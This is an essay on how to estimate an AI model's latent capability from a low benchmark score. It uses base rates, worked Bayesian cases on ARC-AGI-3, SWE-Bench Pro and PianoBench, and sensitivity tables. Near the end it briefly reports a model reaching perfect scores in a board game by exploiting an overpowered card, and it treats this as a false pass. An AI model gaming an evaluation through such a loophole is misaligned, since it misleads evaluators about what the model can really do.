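The original ARC benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, is a good reason not to assume that every low score will soon rise. It appeared in 2019 and consists of puzzles made of small coloured grids. A person sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid, usually in about 30 seconds. Two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

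The first contest, in 2020, attracted 913 teams. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, the winning program solved about 20% of the private tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Similar programs dominated for the next three years, including two more contests that each offered $100,000 in prizes. Meanwhile, developers trained much larger language models on much more text, which improved scores on most benchmarks but barely helped on this one.

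Scores finally rose in 2024, when a contest with over $1 million in prizes drew 1,430 teams. The new technique, test-time training, reached 53.5% by training a model further on each puzzle's examples just before it answered. Around the same time, OpenAI introduced o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer. Running o3 cost about $4,500 per task, but by February 2026, Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 96% for about $7 per task. Yet the ARC Prize Foundation reports that the latest base models, which answer without such reasoning, still did poorly in March 2026.

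Developers' neglect of a test is not evidence that a model has the capability it measures. In 2021, a forecaster who dismissed a language model's low score on these puzzles because laboratories had neglected them would have been wrong about what a modest amount of effort could achieve. Neither better prompts nor much larger models solved the puzzles.

It is harder to say whether the models of 2021 could have done better with methods nobody had yet discovered. Later results suggest that the lack of the right method was a bigger obstacle than model size or computing power. Chollet and colleagues describe a network with only 7 million parameters that scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, and another with 76,000 parameters and no pretraining that scored 20% on the public evaluation tasks by training on one puzzle at a time. Neither is a language model, but both are far smaller than the language models of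 2021. C was probably false in 2021 if its budget includes only known methods, but it may have been true if the budget includes any method someone might discover.

### How long benchmarks last

In an interview published by Epoch AI, the host's impression is that most benchmarks now last only months before models reach the top scores, while very good ones last a year or two. The main example in the interview is GPQA, a set of difficult science questions released at the end of 2023. Scores jumped with o1, but according to Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, models only really mastered it in the winter of 2025. Models beat many supposedly hard mathematics benchmarks as soon as o1 came out.

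Burnham says GPQA lasted longer partly because it was carefully and expensively built, with experts testing one another's questions. He also describes progress as uneven. Models solved many older language tests at about the time of GPT-4, a group of mathematics tests when reasoning models arrived, and another group when coding agents began to work well. A low score can be out of date within months if it comes just before one of these jumps, but may last for years if it comes just after.

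People who build benchmarks have both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. In January 2025, Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% on HLE by the end of the year, but the top leaderboard score was only about 38% in early 2026. They gave no probability, so we cannot say how wrong they were.

Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI made the opposite mistake with MirrorCode, a benchmark built with METR. It asks a model to reproduce a program from its documentation, without seeing the source code. Adamczewski intended it to be very hard, but models had mastered many of the early tasks before its release. They reproduced one program of about 16,000 lines, which he guesses would take an experienced engineer several weeks. Models had still not solved the hardest tasks, at around 100,000 lines, after using up to a billion tokens, though his best guess was that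 more tokens would be enough.

### Turning the record into a base rate

A base rate is how often something happened in similar past cases. To calculate one for low benchmark scores, a forecaster has to choose the cases and define success before looking at the outcomes. For example, the cases could be all benchmarks on which the best model initially scored below 10%, and success could mean that some model reached 40% within two years.

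Of the four benchmarks whose histories appear above, HLE, the Remote Labor Index and ARC-AGI-2 meet that definition of success and ARC-AGI-1 does not. ARC-AGI-1 is a loose fit for this group, since its early scores came from contest programs and reached about 20%. Four cases are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If every rate from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand, the best estimate after these four cases is 67%, with a 90% chance that the true rate is between about 34% and 92%. That range is too narrow, because the calculation assumes the cases are independent and fairly chosen.

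The largest bias is probably that people hear mostly about famous benchmarks. Suppose 200 benchmarks start with low scores and laboratories work on only the 50 famous ones. Within two years, models reach the target on 40 of those 50 but on only 45 of the other 150. Someone who has heard only of the famous benchmarks would estimate a success rate of 80%, but the rate across all 200 is 43%. The rate for neglected domains is 30%, and this is the relevant rate for most questions about latent capability. If nobody retests an obscure benchmark, its outcome is unknown and should not count as a failure.

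Looking only at the benchmarks in use today biases the count in the other direction, because makers and evaluators retire the ones that models have mastered. Suppose makers release 12 benchmarks a year, half of which last six months and half of which last four years. At any moment about 3 short-lived benchmarks and 24 long-lived ones are in use, so almost 90% of current benchmarks are long-lived, although only half of those released are. A forecaster should therefore count from a list of releases, such as every benchmark paper at a particular conference, rather than from a current leaderboard.

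The three fast rises also happened in the same two years and shared some causes, so they are closer to one observation than to three. Suppose there is a 50% chance of another jump in general ability in the next two years, and that models would reach the target on 80% of low-scoring benchmarks with the jump and 20% without it. The base rate is then 50%, but a forecaster who follows ten of these benchmarks should expect about eight successes or about two, and should not be confident of five.

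A base rate from benchmarks with low scores already reflects the low score, as does an index that includes the benchmark. Burnham recommends that benchmark makers test models on a few sample tasks early and consider another project if the models can already do them. Suppose makers have 100 ideas, and modest work would enable a model to do the task in 60 of them. Quick trials identify 30 of those 60, so the makers drop them and publish the other 70. Modest work would be enough for 30 of the 70 published benchmarks, or 43%.

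A forecaster who starts from all the ideas, at 60%, and applies the likelihood ratio of 0.5 gets the same 43%. One who starts from the published benchmarks, at 43%, and applies the ratio again counts the low score twice and gets 27%, which is too low. The 43% should change only if this test was better or worse than usual at detecting capability. If it would have detected 80% of capable models instead of 50%, the ratio is 0.2 instead of 0.5, so the forecaster multiplies the odds at 43% by 0.2 / 0.5 and gets 23%.

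The last adjustment is needed because a later model's success doesn't mean the original model could have succeeded. Suppose later models reach the target on 70 of 100 low-scoring benchmarks within two years, and modest work on the original model would have been enough on 25 of those 70. If it would have been enough on almost none of the other 30, the base rate for C is about 25%. The 70% is close to an upper limit on that rate, since a later model will usually succeed wherever modest work on the original would have been enough.

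The figure of 25 is the hard one to find, because leaderboards record new models and seldom retest old ones. Researchers can check it with open models, since anyone can still download the version that scored low. Retesting a few dozen of these models with better harnesses and light fine-tuning, on benchmarks chosen without regard to fame, would give forecasters a much better base rate than the histories of HLE and ARC.

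## Worked assessments with numbers

To turn a low score into a probability with the simple model of sensitivity, a forecaster has to choose five numbers: the prior for claim C, the chance that developer attention had prepared the model (a), the chance that transfer had (t), elicitation quality (q) and the false-pass rate (f). These are judgements, because nobody can measure them for a single model on a single benchmark. Anyone who disagrees with one can change it and quickly redo the arithmetic.

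### Case 1: the same model with better settings

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness. Let C be that this model would score at least 30% on those games with better settings and no other change. OpenAI then changed two settings and got 38.3%, so we know that C was true. A forecaster who had not seen that result might have chosen these inputs:

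- The prior is 0.5. A target of 30% is well below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester, but better settings are the smallest of the effort budgets.
- The value of a is 0.1. ARC-AGI-3 was only four months old, and OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.5, had an official score of 0.4%, so OpenAI had probably done little to prepare for the games.
- The value of t is 0.5. GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten several commercial games. But in Baba Is You, a game about changing the rules and probably the one most like ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI mentions only the first stages.
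- The value of q is 0.2. The harness deleted the model's reasoning after every move, in games that reward learning from earlier moves. OpenAI adds that a low score on another public benchmark had surprised its staff before, and that the cause was again a generic harness that dropped reasoning.
- The value of f is 0.01. Random moves would almost never earn 30% under a rule that squares the model's efficiency.

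The chance that attention or transfer had prepared the model is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.55. Multiplying by q gives a sensitivity of 0.11, so the model would score low 89% of the time even if C were true. The likelihood ratio is 0.89 / 0.99, or 0.90, and the probability of C falls from 0.50 to 0.47. A reader who trusted the harness and set q to 0.9 would get a ratio of 0.51 and a probability of 0.34.

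The outcome favours the first forecaster only slightly, because the 0.47 they gave to the truth is 1.4 times the second forecaster's 0.34. It would take many cases like this to show who chooses q better.

This case also benefits from hindsight. Anyone who sets the target at 30% today knows that the model scored 38.3%, and the same experiment would not have shown that C was true if the target had been 40%. The low value of q is also easier to defend now. Early in July, a careful forecaster would probably have used 0.3 to 0.6, the usual range for a single generic harness, and ended up between 0.46 and 0.40.

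Evidence from outside OpenAI supports the diagnosis of lost memory. *PRO-LONG* (2026) describes a harness that gives a model a memory it can search with code. With this harness, GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2% on the public games in single attempts. Its official score was 0.4%, probably on different games, but the change of games could hardly explain such a large gap. PRO-LONG ran GPT-5.5 inside Codex, OpenAI's coding software, so this gain required more than a change of settings.

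### Case 2: coding tasks that more computing did not solve

Developers have worked on programming for years, and several sell their own coding harnesses. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) tested OpenAI's model in Codex, Anthropic's models in Claude Code and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 in Muse Code. The three companies' best models scored between 67 and 70 on its index of coding agents.

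In the UK AI Security Institute's tests on SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling the token budget added only 0.3 points, so most failures persisted. Figures from McFadyen and colleagues imply that the six models solved about 53% of tasks with their first answer and about 68% with any of their answers, which means about a third of attempts still failed.

Let C be the claim that GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, could solve at least half of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that none of the four models from 2025 solved, given a few weeks of work on its harness and light fine-tuning. Choosing tasks that the older models failed avoids selecting for GPT-5.4's own failures. GPT-5.4 probably scored low on these tasks, because newer models solved only slightly more of SWE-Bench Pro than older ones. That gain was the smallest among the six benchmarks on which McFadyen and colleagues compared newer and older models.

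An a of 0.95 is reasonable in a domain where laboratories compete this hard. The model had tools, a very large budget, ten attempts at each task and the chance to answer again, which supports a q of 0.9. f can stay at 0.01, since code rarely passes a test suite by luck. Keeping t and the prior at 0.5 makes this case easy to compare with the first, though 0.5 is a generous prior for tasks that four strong models had failed.

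The chance that attention or transfer prepared the model is 1 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975, and the sensitivity is 0.88. The likelihood ratio is 0.12, so the probability of C falls from 0.50 to 0.11.

The weakest input is q, because McFadyen and colleagues used one simple harness and caution that other harnesses or tools might produce larger gains. If Codex and Claude Code fail on the same tasks, a q of 0.9 is about right. Without that evidence, 0.75 would be safer, and the answer would be 0.21.

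Some of the leftover tasks may also be broken, since even capable models fail faulty tasks. Experts checked physics questions from six benchmarks for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) and found flaws in all six. GPT-5.6 Sol had a reported score of 32% on one of these benchmarks, but it averaged over 87% on the questions the experts checked and kept. Those questions may have been easier than the rest, so the model's corrected score on the full benchmark might be lower.

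Faults like these would affect two versions of C differently. If C is about the published tasks, broken tasks make C less likely, because fine-tuning cannot repair a bad test. If C is about programming work of that difficulty, broken tasks make the low score less informative. With q at 0.5, the probability of the second version would be 0.34.

### Case 3: hearing what a piano plays

Bradshaw, Bukey and colleagues (2026), in *PianoBench*, asked AI models 250 multiple-choice questions about short piano passages, on matters from the notes in a chord to the style of an accompaniment. They took the passages, which typically last 11 seconds, from teaching videos. Each model answered from the recording, from a written list of the notes, or from the question alone. The last version shows how far a model can get on clues in the wording. These are some of the results, published in November 2026:

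| Model | Question alone | With the recording | With a list of the notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 Omni (thinking) | 42.4% | 46.8% | 47.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B (thinking) | 44.8% | 45.2% | 58.4% |
| Inkling | 47.2% | 46.8% | 66.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 48.8% | 55.6% | 86.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.0% | 64.0% | 88.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 63.6% | 80.4% | 89.2% |

Inkling, an open model, got 118 questions right without any music, 117 with the recording, and 166 with a list of the notes. It can evidently reason about the passages but seems to get almost no information from the recordings.

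Whether Inkling could reach 60% from recordings depends first on what the effort budget allows. The researchers made the lists of notes by running a transcription program on the recordings. If the budget allows that program, Inkling has already passed with 66.4%, although the researchers favoured passages that had transcribed well. The budget should rule out transcription software, because the open question is whether the model itself could learn to answer from the audio.

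Gemma 4 12B would be a worse choice for this test because the researchers used it to find wrong answers that were tempting without the music. Its low scores therefore partly reflect how they selected those wrong answers.

Developers had worked on music, but apparently in a different way. Where they document their training data, it relies heavily on captions and questions about whole tracks, which seldom describe particular chords or phrases. Music Flamingo, a specialist model trained with such data, scored only 42.4% from the recordings. A direct count of suitable training material would be better evidence. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), a test in obscure programming languages, reports that GitHub had between 340 and over 60,000 times as many repositories in Python as in each of those languages. It also argues that laboratories have little reason to train models on languages with almost no commercial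 use.

General ability carries over well to reasoning about notes but not to hearing them. Gemini 3.8 Flash did very well with the lists, but it scored only 2 points higher with the recordings than with no music. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained almost 17 points from the recordings, so a general-purpose model can learn to hear some of this. Outsiders can't tell whether it learned through transfer or because Google trained it on music.

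Poor sound does not explain Inkling's score. When the researchers played the same notes on a virtual piano, Inkling scored 47.6%. More reasoning may not help either, judging by two Qwen models. Reasoning raised Qwen 3.5 9B from 50.0% to 70.0% on the lists of notes, but Qwen 3 Omni did slightly worse on recordings when it reasoned first.

The prior should be fairly low, because light fine-tuning would have to teach Inkling to hear. Bradshaw and colleagues trained another Qwen model on piano lessons in which the teacher's words alternate with the notes played. This raised its score from 42.8% to 56.0%, but training did not help when they separated the words from the notes. Inkling needs a similar gain, about 13 points, but from sound and with far less data than the 20,000 hours of lessons in their collection.

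A forecaster can record the whole assessment in a form like this one, so that others can check each part:

| Item | Entry for Case 3 |
|---|---|
| Claim | Inkling would answer at least 60% of new questions like PianoBench's correctly from recordings |
| Effort budget | Two engineers for four weeks and 1,000 training examples, with no transcription program |
| Score | 46.8% with the recording and 47.2% without, on 250 questions (a margin of about 6 points) |
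| Prior: 0.3 | The model reasons well about notes, but a small training set would have to improve its hearing |
| a: 0.15 | Documented music training mostly concerns whole tracks, and a specialist model also scored low |
| t: 0.2 | Models that are strong with lists of notes often gain little from recordings |
| q: 0.6 | Two kinds of audio gave the same result, but nobody is known to have tuned the setup for Inkling |
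| f: 0.01 | A model that gets 47% without hearing would almost never reach 60% by luck |
| Probability of C | 0.26, with a range of 0.08 to 0.45 |
| What would change it | A training run, or a simple test of whether Inkling can name single notes and chords |

The chance that attention or transfer had prepared the model is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8, or 0.32. The sensitivity is therefore 0.19 and the likelihood ratio is 0.82, so the low score reduces the probability of C only slightly, from 0.30 to 0.26.

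The line for the score should also state how the evaluator counted unfinished work. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, for example, notes that if a model did not produce a full set of outputs, the remaining tasks counted as wrong.

### Which input matters most

In the next table, one input varies at a time while the others stay at their chosen values. Each cell gives the input's range, followed by the probability of C at each end.

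| Input | Case 1 (0.47) | Case 2 (0.11) | Case 3 (0.26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.3–0.7: from 0.28 to 0.68 | 0.2–0.6: from 0.03 to 0.16 | 0.1–0.5: from 0.08 to 0.45 |
| a | 0.02–0.5: from 0.48 to 0.46 | 0.8–0.99: from 0.16 to 0.10 | 0.05–0.4: from 0.27 to 0.23 |
| t | 0.2–0.8: from 0.49 to 0.46 | 0.2–0.8: from 0.12 to 0.10 | 0.05–0.5: from 0.28 to 0.22 |
| q | 0.1–0.9: from 0.49 to 0.34 | 0.5–0.95: from 0.34 to 0.07 | 0.3–0.9: from 0.28 to 0.24 |
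| f | 0–0.1: from 0.47 to 0.50 | 0–0.1: from 0.11 to 0.12 | 0–0.1: from 0.26 to 0.28 |

The prior matters most in Cases 1 and 3, because the low score hardly changes it. The best way to improve either estimate in an afternoon is to check how often modest work has succeeded with similar tasks and models. The range of 0.08 to 0.45 in the form for Case 3 comes entirely from uncertainty about the prior.

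In Case 2, q matters most, so the afternoon is better spent checking whether the leftover tasks are faulty and whether other harnesses also fail on them.

Varying one input at a time can hide how the inputs interact. In Case 1, raising t from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the answer by less than 2 points, because the harness would have hidden most of the extra skill. If q is 0.9, the same change lowers it by 13 points, from 0.34 to 0.21. So if a harness turns out to be better than expected, it becomes more important to estimate the other inputs carefully.

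### What one more test is worth

Suppose outsiders can train another model, which has the same inputs as in Case 1 and a budget that includes light fine-tuning. The probability of C is again 0.47. The forecaster could repair the harness and do a small training run, repair the harness and retest without training, or train the model and test it on the old harness. The chance of a pass in the first row is a judgement, and the chances in the other two rows follow from the inputs. The false-pass rate is 0.01 throughout.

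| Next test | Chance of a pass if C is true | Probability of C after a failure | Probability of C after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small training run, repaired harness (q = 0.9) | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.98 |
| No training, repaired harness (q = 0.9) | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| Flawless training, original harness | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.90 |

The last row assumes that the original harness blocks 80% of capable models, and therefore about 90% of the capable models that scored low on it.

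How much a test is worth depends on the decision it informs. Suppose a company would gain $200,000 from a project if C is true and lose $250,000 if it is false. At a probability of 0.47, the company should turn the project down. With the small training run, it could go ahead only after a pass, which would happen about a third of the time. The expected gain is roughly $65,000, so the run is worth doing if it costs less than that. If the company would go ahead after a fail (0.21) as well as after a pass (0.98), the run is worth nothing to it.

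A run like this can change the assessment a great deal. In *FrontierMat* (2026), a benchmark of materials research problems, training for the domain raised the score of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, from 36.7% to 55.4%, slightly above the 53.7% scored by GPT-6 Astra, a far more general model. If the target had been 50%, the training would have shown that C was true of the Qwen model, provided it fitted within the budget.

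Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports that models played Earthborne Rangers, a complex card-based game, up to 30 times in a row. They scored far below an expert's 20 out of 21 objectives and showed little sign of learning. A guide written by an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives to their scores, though Epoch AI later found a larger effect with a better guide.

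In October, Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored perfectly in over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which they then banned. That counts as a pass if the claim is only about the score. If the claim is that a model can learn the game and play it well, such a loophole makes a false pass much more likely. If f is 0.3, a pass in the small training run would raise the probability of C from 0.47 to only 0.68.

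In Case 3, the equivalent loophole is the wording of the questions. Fine-tuning could teach Inkling to pick the right answer from the wording alone, so its tester should rerun the no-music control after training. If the scores with and without music have risen by the same amount, the model has not learned to use the music.

### Common mistakes

Ignoring the score from a faulty test would put a forecaster's estimate off by only 3 points in Case 1, but in Case 2 it would leave the estimate at 0.50 instead of lowering it to 0.11. A faulty setup can also understate the ability of a model that really is weak. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) reports that GPT-5's average progress in NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game, rose from 1.78% with basic moves to 4.64% with ready-made code for common actions. The basic moves had held the model back, but it still made very little progress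 with the better interface.

Another mistake is to defend a claim by allowing ever more effort. Epoch AI considers it plausible that focused training would improve play at Earthborne Rangers, and it probably would. But unless the claim specifies a training budget, no failed attempt can disprove it, because more training might have worked. In Case 3, if a well-run attempt with 1,000 examples leaves Inkling at 50%, the forecaster should greatly lower the probability of C. Someone who then proposes 10,000 examples is making a new claim and should give it a separate probability.

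Forecasters also confuse what later models will do with what the tested model could have done. *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel* (Chen, 2026) reports that leading models, which have quickly become good at the game, now win up to 20% of games even at the hardest setting. But this doesn't show that older models would have won with modest developer effort.

Keeping two separate numbers avoids the confusion. Suppose the probability that some new model will reach 60% on PianoBench's recordings within a year is 0.8 if C is true of Inkling and 0.6 if it is false. If C has a probability of 0.26, the overall probability that a new model will reach 60% is 0.65. Both figures are useful, but 0.65 is two and a half times the probability that Inkling has the latent capability.
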